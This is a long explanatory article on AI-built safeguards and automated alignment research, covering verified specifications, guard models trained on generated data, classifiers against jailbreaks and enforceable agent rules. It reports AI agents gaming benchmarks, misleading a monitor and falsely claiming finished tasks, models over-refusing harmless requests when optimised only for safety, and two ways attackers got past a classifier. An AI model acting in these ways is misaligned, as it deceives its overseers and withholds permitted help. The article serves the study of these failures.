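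Judging specifications by how often they pass verification makes this problem harder to detect. On correct programs, GPT-5.5's specifications passed 36.6% of the time when it received only the code, and 25.2% when it also received the requirement. In one problem, the requirement defined a growing diamond of cells step by step, while the program used a direct formula. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification, and the proof was trivial. Given the requirement too, it wrote the step-by-step definition, which was closer to the problem, but the verifier couldn't prove that this definition matched the program's formula. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that most research evaluates specifications indirectly, by checking whether a given program satisfies them. The stricter alternative is to prove a generated specification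 equivalent to a trusted one, but even the best models rarely manage such proofs.

Wang and colleagues also tried giving the verifier's feedback to the model and letting it revise, with a second model checking whether the specification matched the requirement. On correct programs, this raised the three models' combined success rate from 18.5% to 24.3%. On faulty programs the gain was smaller, from 25.0% to 29.5%, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with revision. When a proof fails, the model has to determine whether the program or the specification is wrong, and changing the specification to fit the program is often the easiest way to make the proof succeed. In VeriGuard's last step, too, the model can respond to a failed proof by revising the constraints instead of the function.

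## Experiments in which AI produces safeguards by training

A safeguard can also be part of a trained model, with no code for a verifier to check. Examples of permitted and forbidden behaviour then replace the specification, and a language model can write those examples. In an experiment from August 2026, AI agents also designed the training, and their methods beat those proposed by experienced researchers. The agents improved nearly everything they set out to improve. Critics reply that nobody can yet measure the most important facts about a model's safety.

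### Guard models trained on generated examples

A judge model needs many examples of bad behaviour to learn from, and few companies have collected enough from their own agents. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, generate the examples instead. Their generator, AuraGen, writes harmless plans for an agent, inserts a risk of a chosen type and difficulty, and uses an automated scorer to discard poor results. They then train a small model called Safiron on these plans. Safiron reads an agent's plan before any step runs and, if the plan is risky, flags it, names the type of risk and gives a reason.

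Inserting the risks makes labelling easy, because the generator has a record of which plans it altered. But the labels cover only what the generator treats as a risk. For the office agent, the generator might take a plan to send out the minutes and add a supplier's address to the recipients. If it didn't treat sending them to the "partners" list as a risk, a plan to do that would stay among the harmless examples, and Safiron would learn to approve it.

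*StepGuard* (2026) points out another gap in AuraGen, which labels whole plans and doesn't model what the agent observes between steps. An instruction hidden in an email reaches the agent only when it opens the email, and by then a guardrail that judges only plans may already have approved the task. Newer projects also vary the source of the examples. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) used 74 open models to generate its data, which should reduce the influence of any one model's quirks but not of the mistakes they share.

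Anthropic has tested a guardrail of this kind on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains classifiers on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. When the threats change, the company can edit the rules and generate new data. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to computing costs.

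Attackers then found two ways past it. They could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a block of code and have the model reassemble it, or have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that its reply looked harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a version that judges each reply together with the question. A probe that needs very little computation first examines the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The whole system refuses about one request in 2,000 and adds roughly 1% to the computation required.

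People tested four designs by trying to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of them:

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
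| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The last improvement could be luck. At the third design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily happen by chance. Experts outside the paid testing programme broke the third design on all the questions, with automated tools and a lot of effort, but nobody managed this against the final design in 1,700 hours of testing.

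This is still better evidence than most generated guardrails have. Human attackers looked for the failures, so the tests didn't come from the model that wrote the training data, and Anthropic measured refusals on real traffic. However, the tests concern dangerous answers in conversation, so they don't show how well the same kind of training would control an agent's actions.

### Agents that design the training

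In these projects, people still decided how to train the guard. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave that job to automated alignment researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It covers ten "alignment failures", ways in which a model behaves contrary to its developers' intentions:

- sycophancy, or caving in to a user's mistaken belief
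- compliance with jailbreaks
- obedience to prompt injection
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

The models under repair were small open ones with 2 to 7 billion parameters, chosen because they had plenty of room for improvement. For each failure, the system works as follows:

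1. Four "librarian" agents read the published research and write a shared guide to known methods.
2. Five researcher agents work in parallel. Each one reads the guide and a leaderboard of earlier results, chooses a method, and writes a short paper about it before any result exists.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects any method that uses benchmark data, copies Claude's answers or generates data with a larger model. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
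4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result. The agent then starts again with its notes from earlier rounds.

A run lasts up to 48 hours and produces about 150 scored methods. The ban on copying Claude matters because imitating a better-behaved model would easily fix a small model but wouldn't help anyone repair the strongest model available.

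Each failure has three to five benchmarks that the agents try to improve. For a benchmark *b*, the evaluator computes the share of the gap to a perfect score that the method closes:

closed<sub>b</sub> = (score<sub>b</sub> − baseline<sub>b</sub>) / (1 − baseline<sub>b</sub>)

If a model scored 0.6 before training and 0.9 after, the method closed 75% of the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* shares. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is 0.

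| Gaps closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 0% | 53% | 0% |
| 80%, 80%, 10% | 57% | 40% |
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 50% |

Unlike the weighted sum in AutoRAS, this score gives an agent no credit for fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Sycophancy was among the hardest, and its main run peaked at 26.4%. For deception, the agents worked on Gemma-2-2B, which states a fact correctly when asked neutrally but may contradict it if the user offers a $200 tip for a more welcome answer. The best method collects the model's answers to neutral questions and trains it to give the same answers under pressure. Because this training alone might teach the model to contradict everything, the method adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a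 statement is true or false, and trains the model to correct only the false one.

### How far the repairs carried over

Better benchmark scores could mean that the agents had exploited quirks of the benchmarks. To test how much using several benchmarks protects against this, Chen and colleagues ran one team of agents against a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two other prompt-injection benchmarks from the main experiment, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

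The results carried over much better when the search used several benchmarks. For each failure, the evaluator kept one more benchmark that the agents had no permission to read, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark for all ten failures. Some of these tests were more demanding than others. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark involves agents with tools, which the search benchmarks don't. For power seeking, it consists of more games from a collection that the agents had already used.

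The researchers then picked the leading method with the best held-out score and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where the improvement persisted. They also audited the trained models with Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and another scores the worst moment of the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length.

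For two failures they audited several methods from the leaderboard, and the results differ a lot:

| Failure | Untrained model | Median method | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

In the audit, the winner covered 86% of the distance to a score of 1 on prompt injection but only 28% on deception, where it had closed more than 80% of the gap on the benchmarks. The median deception method did as well in the audit as the winner, so the winner's extra gains on the benchmarks brought no visible benefit there. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each failure. The audit is also a harsher measure, since one bad moment determines the score. Even so, someone who saw only the benchmark result for deception would expect a far more honest model than the auditor found.

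The auditor and the judge were both Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the researcher agents and their monitors were Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share some faults. Public benchmarks, some with fixed scoring rules, provide a partial check on this.

### Capability, refusals and cheating

Training that makes a model safer can also make it less useful. The evaluator therefore tests general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejects a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the original model's. The instruction test has only 200 prompts, so each interval extends about 6 or 7 points either way, and the check misses drops of less than roughly 11 to 13 points on this test.

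Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would have fallen only about once in a thousand times. Anthropic describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities", but this check can't establish that. Chen and colleagues make the more careful claim that it rules out a collapse.

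The drop could matter for the office agent, because prompt injection was one of the five failures. The test uses simple instructions that code can verify, so it provides little direct evidence about company policy. But when the mail rule is a sentence in the prompt, training the model to ignore outsiders' instructions is a poor tradeoff if it also makes the model less reliable at following the company's.

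Refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe. In a further experiment, teams optimised one jailbreak benchmark at a time, and a separate check rejected methods that refused too many harmless requests. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, the rejected methods closed 95.2% of the gap, while the accepted ones closed 43.1%. The search found models that answered as few as 6% of harmless prompts, below the required minimum of 58%.

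The same thing happened when twelve agents spent a week on ten failures at once, first with a 32-billion-parameter model and then with a 72-billion-parameter one. On the smaller model, the best accepted method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one 48.0, and every method in between failed because it refused too much. A search for better harnesses may delete a safeguard, but rewarding only safety will produce severe over-blocking unless the over-blocking is measured.

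Cheating was less common, and models that read the full record of every attempt confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance. Ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the monitor about a banned plan. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported method. The 2.4% covers only cheating that the monitoring models detected, partly from the agents' written reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitoring models caught most of the cheating, but warns that future models may not reveal their intentions in their written reasoning.

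Honest agents also benefit from luck when the leaderboard picks the best of 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It makes the agents look better in the comparison with human researchers, but it can't explain a score of 85%, and it doesn't affect the held-out result in the same way.

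### The comparison with human researchers

Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety were paid to propose training methods. Each had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

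Anthropic's summary gives the example of deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. This compares the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, with the *average* of six people's ideas. The same summary says the agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that the human proposal closed between 62% and 71% of the gap. That proposal used the same central mechanism as the agents' method, training the model to give its own honest answers under pressure.

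The humans also couldn't revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An agent in that position would have received its score and tried again. At the pace of a full run, a team of five agents could make at least 20 attempts in 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues therefore see this as evidence that agents can find promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.

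They also tested whether human ideas help an agent that can revise them. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. This suggests that the agents may not need an expert to choose their starting direction, and that the starting idea matters little when an agent can test 150 variations. If so, the human researchers' main disadvantage was that they had only one attempt. Agents that started from different human ideas also soon converged. In an experiment on jailbreaks, teams with five different ideas lost their extra variety within about 20 attempts.

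### Repairing a stronger model

Small open models are convenient to experiment on, but AI companies would like to use today's model to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this, using Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is only slightly weaker, at 156 points to 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

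In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 datasets. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, and Anthropic calls this approach roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

That comparison favours the agent. The early version had already received some training with alignment data, and production training has many aims besides a high score in one audit. The search also optimised the audit score directly, whereas in the main experiments nobody had used Petri to choose the methods. Chen and colleagues report no held-out test for this run. The result shows that a slightly weaker model can raise a stronger one's audit score quickly and cheaply, but the resulting model may differ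 from the released one more in ordinary use than the 7-point gap suggests.

### Two earlier experiments

Agents had already produced repairs that worked well on their own tests and less well elsewhere. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of a model's bad behaviour. The agent hypothesises which kinds of request trigger the behaviour and generates 20 harmful and 20 harmless requests for each hypothesis. It then trains the model repeatedly, adjusting the mixture of examples each time. The aim was a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on capability tests, and as few unnecessary refusals as possible.

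After A3 trained Qwen-2.5-7B to be less sycophantic, the model's failure rate on A3's generated test was 5.3%, even though that test used kinds of request left out of training. On an outside benchmark, the rate fell from 68% to 42%. The tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a company with only the generated test would have thought the problem almost solved. On an outside test of political neutrality, where higher is better, the score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. A3 improved Llama-3.1-8B less, because that model lost other abilities so easily that the agent had to devote 85% of the training data to preserving them.

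The other forerunner, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), concerns how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A weak model stands in for the people and trains a stronger one. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

PGR = (strong model taught by weak one − weak model) / (strong model at its best − weak model)

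Two human researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had not worked on mathematics or programming, where their best method scored 0.94 and 0.47 respectively. Their second-best method did well on mathematics but made programming results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

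The agents also cheated in ways that would have raised their scores on ordinary metrics. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code was correct, but ran the code instead. Anthropic disqualified these entries. It concluded that the bottleneck in this kind of research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them, and that people would still need to inspect both results and methods.

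### When nobody can judge the work

The strongest objection to automated alignment research came in May 2026 from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) assume that the AI agents aren't sabotaging anything, and argue that honest agents could still convince people that a dangerous model is safe.

They first distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" tasks, where experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, are easy for people to judge. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement is *systematically* wrong about them. One example is deciding what a model's honesty in a laboratory test implies about its behaviour when it has real power. Researchers can't measure that behaviour directly, so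 they measure a substitute and argue that it is relevant.

Agents trained on such judgements learn to produce research that people approve of. Mistakes that reviewers would notice become rarer, while those they tend to miss remain. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent names the file for a scheming test `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers hurry, and may eventually use arguments that no human can follow.

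It is even harder to combine many results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2<sup>10</sup>, about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 10%, even though each paper can still have a 20% chance of being wrong. Checking the papers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because the mistake is in combining them as if their errors were independent. AI agents make such shared errors more likely if they have the same weights, training data and habits.

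Science usually recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium that supposedly carried light, after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety can't rely on this process, since an overconfident assessment might lead someone to release a dangerous model before anyone found the error.

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues at the Institute, Griffin (2026) explains why safety is unusual in this respect. Testing a drug directly means giving it to patients, who may die if it fails, while testing it in a petri dish is harmless but less informative. A company training AI to be productive can move gradually from safe, indirect tests to direct ones, such as whether the AI makes money. But nobody can test a possibly misaligned superintelligence by releasing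 it, observing the catastrophe and then correcting the model. Griffin thinks much depends on whether researchers can find tests of alignment that are both reasonably safe and reasonably direct.

Most office safeguards can be tested in simulation. A company can build a copy of its mail system, run the agent in it and count the messages that would have reached outsiders. The agent's mistakes there harm nobody. The simulation may omit something, but most mistakes in real use would be survivable. Such omissions are a much more serious problem for systems whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

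It is also an argument rather than a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task 29% of the time. These tests show that current agents produce misleading work, but people detected every case counted. Such counts can't show how many errors people miss, or whether AI research contains more missed errors than human research.

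### Checking the work and checking the worker

Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues and agree that automated research can be dangerous where flawed human judgement decides what counts as success. They mostly avoid this objection by choosing problems where a benchmark measures success. They say that their results may not extend to open-ended research, and that new or rare failures may have no benchmark to optimise.

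This restriction removes human judgement from the scoring of each method, but people still have to choose the benchmarks and decide what a high score implies about real use. The researchers admitted a benchmark after manually inspecting about 25 examples and 25 model responses. Much can depend on how people interpret the scores. In the deception audit, the same repair closes over 80% of the gap by one measure and 28% by another.

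The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offered a more general answer in a 2025 essay. He distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a physics textbook by working through its claims, or by considering its authors' reputation and the review it went through. Most real evaluation combines the two. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. Likewise, a code review that catches honest mistakes but not deliberately hidden ones can be enough if there is separate evidence that the programmer isn't hiding anything.

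The August study used both kinds of evaluation. Held-out benchmarks and audits tested the outputs, while the monitors examined the process by reading the code and the agents' reasoning. Each kind makes the other more informative, because a good held-out score is stronger evidence if the agent had no access to the data, as is a transcript that shows no problems if the method also works on a new test.

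For work that people can't check directly, Carlsmith proposes studying how well AI generalises from work they can check. If people can evaluate physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives some evidence about level 3. Bowkis and colleagues consider this strategy incomplete, because nobody can confirm that the model generalises to level 3 without a way to evaluate its work there. They want either a theory that predicts when such generalisation works or better methods for judging the hard task itself. Carlsmith's goal is more modest than theirs, however, because he asks only for research as good as that of the best human experts, which is easier to evaluate than the work of a superintelligence.

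Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* also divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. The first only has to improve a number. The second is ordinary science, which experiments and mathematics can correct. The third is conceptual work, which people have little way to evaluate except careful thought. Carlsmith is optimistic about automating the first two, and wants to use the results to build better tools for evaluating the third. In a reply, one reader doubts that this can remove a basic asymmetry, which is that progress in capabilities eventually shows up in something objective, such as revenue, while fallible people make the final judgement about alignment.

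So far the experiments mostly concern research aimed at improving a numerical score. They show that agents can improve scores for ten known failures, and that the gains often carry over to tests the agents never saw. They don't test the claim about combining correlated evidence, because no agent had to produce an overall safety assessment. They also can't test the claim about undetected errors, because nobody knows how many errors there were to find.

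Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could measure how often reviewers miss errors. One team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would look for them with AI assistance. The first team would have a list of the errors, so the researchers could calculate the share missed. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, but the experiment would at least give a miss rate, which can't be calculated from the 39 flagged methods in the August study.

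## Reviews of the rules that guardrails are asked to enforce

Researchers can count a guardrail's mistakes only if a rule defines what a mistake is. Hong and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and found that 85% contain no rule precise enough to check. They also examined three policies with precise rules and judged that ordinary code could enforce 74% of those rules. But those policies cover agents with narrow jobs and fixed tools, and the rules developers write for programming agents are much harder to turn into checks.

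### What the benchmarks leave out

Hong and colleagues looked for benchmarks on arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers, up to March 2026. They then sorted the 80 by the kind of agent and by how precisely the benchmark defines forbidden behaviour:

| Rules in the benchmark | General-purpose agents | Domain-specific agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| Goals only | 14 | 5 | 19 |
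| Verifiable rules for the agent | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Verifiable rules for single tasks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unclear | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The 85% are the 68 benchmarks in the top two rows. AgentHarm, for example, has no rules. Its agent is supposed to refuse to help forge a passport but is never instructed to put safety ahead of the user's request. This suits testing what a model refuses on its own, but it gives someone writing a guardrail nothing to implement. The goals use undefined words such as "unsafe".

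CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant for cars, has rules that code can check. Some tool descriptions begin with a marker, and before using those tools the assistant must list the action's details and get an explicit yes. A record of the conversation and tool calls shows whether it did.

Benchmark designers often rely on common sense, and they disagree about what it requires. In MobileSafetyBench, an agent is supposed to ask permission every time it shares private information, while in MPCI-Bench it is supposed to judge whether sharing suits the social situation. Even a single benchmark can be inconsistent. CRMArena-Pro has two tasks in which a user asks almost the same question about whether a sales lead is qualified. The correct response is to refuse on privacy grounds in one task and to answer in the other. An AI system could not infer the privacy rule from these examples, because no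 single rule fits both.

Benchmarks show what researchers focus on, and a bank or hospital may have far more precise rules of its own. The shortage may also be easing. *AgentPolicyForge* (October 2026) builds test cases for ten families of policies and pairs each proposed tool call with the relevant rules, evidence from executing the call, and a verdict.

### A medical policy written by a model

Only five of the 80 benchmarks had verifiable rules that apply across tasks, and four of those concern customer service. Hong and colleagues chose two of the five, CAR-bench and the airline part of τ²-Bench, in which an agent helps customers with flight bookings. For variety they added MedAgentBench, which tests an assistant for electronic medical records and has no safety policy. They had language models write one, so that their own preferences wouldn't tilt the rules towards what code can enforce:

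1. GPT-5.2 received a description of the assistant and its tools and wrote 50 verifiable rules. The prompt didn't mention enforcement.
2. An automated tool running on GPT-5 carried out a *hazard analysis*, which starts from possible harms and derives requirements that would prevent them. It produced 5,138 candidate requirements.
3. The researchers drew a random sample of 205 candidates and grouped them by similarity. A model condensed the groups into 77 requirements.
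4. They drew 20 of the 77 at random, split them into 43 single rules and removed five duplicates.

The remaining 38 rules and the original 50 make up the 88-rule policy. Hong and colleagues then wrote guardrails for 23 of them by hand. The other 65 dropped out for several reasons:

| What became of the rule | Number |
|---|---|
| Out of scope | 31 |
| Code probably can't enforce it | 23 |
| The benchmark already enforced it | 1 |
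| Coding it needs medical expertise | 10 |
| Coded by hand | 23 |

A rule was out of scope if it only gave information, if it concerned the wider system rather than the agent, or if the model had invented an action that the assistant's tools can't perform. So when Mondl and colleagues translated the same 88 rules automatically, they were not simply coding 65 rules that others had neglected.

The study is also a small test of whether AI can write the rules themselves, with mixed results. The models produced far more candidates than a committee would, but over a third of the final rules had no bearing on what the agent could do. The ten rules that needed expertise were incomplete. For example, a model can easily write that an order must use the right dosage unit for the medication, but checking an order requires a list of medications and their units. No clinician reviewed the policy, and random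 sampling discarded most of what the hazard analysis found, so the study can't show whether the 88 rules include the ones that matter most to patients.

### Which rules code can enforce

Hong and colleagues reviewed every candidate rule to see whether any of their six types of check could enforce it. The six types were API validation, schema constraints, temporal logic, information flow, user confirmation and response templates. For the airline agent, API validation could confirm that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Temporal logic could block every other tool until the customer has logged in, and information flow could keep data about other passengers from reaching the agent.

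When they judged a rule enforceable, one of them wrote the guardrail where possible and tried it on the benchmark's data. The results were:

| Policy | Candidate rules | In scope | Enforceable by code | Enforceable by API validation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (τ²-Bench) | 120 | 51 | 42 | 34 |
| Car assistant (CAR-bench) | 18 | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 88 | 57 | 34 | 16 |

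Altogether, code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules in scope, or 74%. Only five of the 93, all in the medical policy, needed temporal logic or information flow, which take more work to build. The other 88 (95%) needed only simple checks. Surprisingly, some of the most basic checks are missing. The airline benchmark's tools, for instance, let the agent cancel a flight that has already departed, and rely on the model not to do it.

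Hong and colleagues call 74% a lower bound because their list of six techniques may be incomplete. That is true for these three policies, but the figure is probably too high for company policies in general. They chose two of the benchmarks because the rules were verifiable and asked GPT-5.2 for verifiable rules in the third, so a policy made up of vague goals could not have been counted.

The rules that were hard to enforce fall into four groups. Some concern the agent's manner, such as requiring a medical assistant to stay neutral. Others forbid the agent to state anything that didn't come from the user or a tool. A third group sets the order of a conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. The last group takes common sense to apply, like the airline's rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

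Rewording can make some of these rules enforceable. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that easily, but a customer who writes "I want my money back for this delay" would get nothing. They regard such substitutions as engineering decisions about cost and remaining risk. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the ideal standard, under which the original wording and the formal rule allow the same actions in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the original wording is ambiguous. An AI system that rewrites rules to make them enforceable will therefore make many small policy changes, and no proof can show that the company would have agreed to them.

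### Violations and task success

In the last part of the study, Hong and colleagues ran agents on the three benchmarks with and without the guardrails. The agent had the full policy in its prompt every time, including when it committed the violations below. For the medical benchmark, they tested two unguarded versions, one in which the agent writes its own web requests to the records system and one in which it has eight specific tools.

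| Test | Runs with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, own web requests, GPT-5 | 39% | 64% | 67% |
| Medical records, eight tools, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

On another 50 medical tasks, a simulated user tried to manipulate the agent into breaking one of the 23 coded rules. Without guardrails, the manipulation succeeded in 78% of runs with web requests and 62% with the eight tools.

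With guardrails, violations fell to 0% in every test, but the way the researchers counted violations guaranteed this result. They used the same guardrails to detect violations, in a mode that records a forbidden call instead of blocking it, so any call they would have counted was already blocked when the guardrails were on. CAR-bench separately measures whether the agent followed the policy throughout, based partly on a model judge. That score rose from 83% to 97%, which is better evidence because the guardrails didn't define the measure.

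The counting method may also have overstated violations by the unguarded agents. Many of the guardrails need information that the original tools don't require. For example, the guarded cancellation tool also takes a customer's ID to check who owns the ticket. When an unguarded agent called a tool without the extra information, the researchers rewound it and asked for the missing item, and counted the run as a violation if the agent couldn't supply it. Some of the violations may therefore have been harmless actions that lacked only this information.

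The guarantee also has a weakness if the agent supplies the extra ID. The agent could look up the ticket's owner and enter that person's ID, and the check would pass no matter who was asking. An airline can prevent this by taking the ID from the customer's login. VeriGuard had a similar weakness because a model extracted the values that its proved function examined.

Task success is the more useful result, because over-blocking would have lowered it. Completion rose in every comparison, though only the gains for the car assistant and across the eight medical tools were statistically significant. The airline gain with GPT-5 was one task in 50. Hong and colleagues read the transcripts and suggest that the error messages helped. A blocked agent was told which rule it had broken and could try a permitted alternative, whereas an unguarded agent carried out the wrong action and stopped. GPT-4o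 and GPT-5 are now old models. Newer ones probably break fewer rules without help and may also gain less from being corrected.

The table also shows that replacing free-form web requests with eight specific tools cut violations from 39% to 23% without any guardrail.

### Agents with a command line

An airline can list everything its booking agent can do and decide what to forbid. A programming agent with a command line can run any program on the machine, including one it has just written, so no such list exists. None of the 55 general-purpose benchmarks in the review had verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, and Hong and colleagues think companies should prefer domain-specific agents partly for this reason.

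Many companies already had fairly constrained agents in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. However, 75% of the teams used no formal benchmark and relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with live users, so many had no fixed test for a generated guardrail to pass.

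For programming agents, the closest counterpart to the study of enforceable rules comes from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*. They collected the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and, with the help of language models, extracted 1,361 rules. Most concern good working practice rather than safety. They sorted the rules by what a program would have to observe to enforce them:

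| What enforcement requires | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| Reading file contents | 38% | Prefer one keyword over another in code |
| Observing one action | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Tracking several actions | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

Only about 300 of the 1,361 rules, or 22%, could become a check from their text alone. A program could observe what it needs for 83% of the rules, but only 26% of those specify the exact commands and files involved. For example, "Run all the tests" doesn't identify the command that runs them, and "never modify upstream source code" doesn't identify the folders. Someone has to find these details in the project or in the user's current request.

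Rules that depend on several actions were also more common than in the narrow policies, where five of 126 needed temporal logic or information flow. These rules are hard to enforce at the tool call, because the agent can commit code from a script, just as the office agent could send mail from a script.

Zheng and colleagues therefore put the check in the operating system, which handles every program the agent starts. They have the agent write the concrete rules, because it has already read the project and can work out which command runs the tests. The agent can add restrictions but can't weaken any that were in place before it started. On 361 personal-assistant tasks, rules that agents generated beforehand prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. A rule that blocks a program by name still fails if the agent writes its own substitute.

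### How developers write their rules

Few developers write security rules for their agents. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai and Li, 2025) found security requirements in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files and testing procedures in 75.9%. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) found that security made up 4.2% of the content of rules files for the programming tool Cursor.

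When developers do write such rules, they often have no way to tell whether anything enforces them. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) examines security rules from 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and checks whether a built-in control, needing no extra code, fully covers each one. A setting can block the command in "Do not run rails credentials", but no built-in control fully covers "Never commit secrets or tokens", because the controls can match commands and file paths but can't recognise a secret inside a file. On a strict reading, 4.4% of the rules had a matching control, and on looser readings up to about 16% did.

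This is consistent with the 74%, because Hong and colleagues counted rules that custom code could enforce, and Yan excluded custom code. AI could close some of the gap by writing the missing checks, though the study has no reliable estimate of how much.

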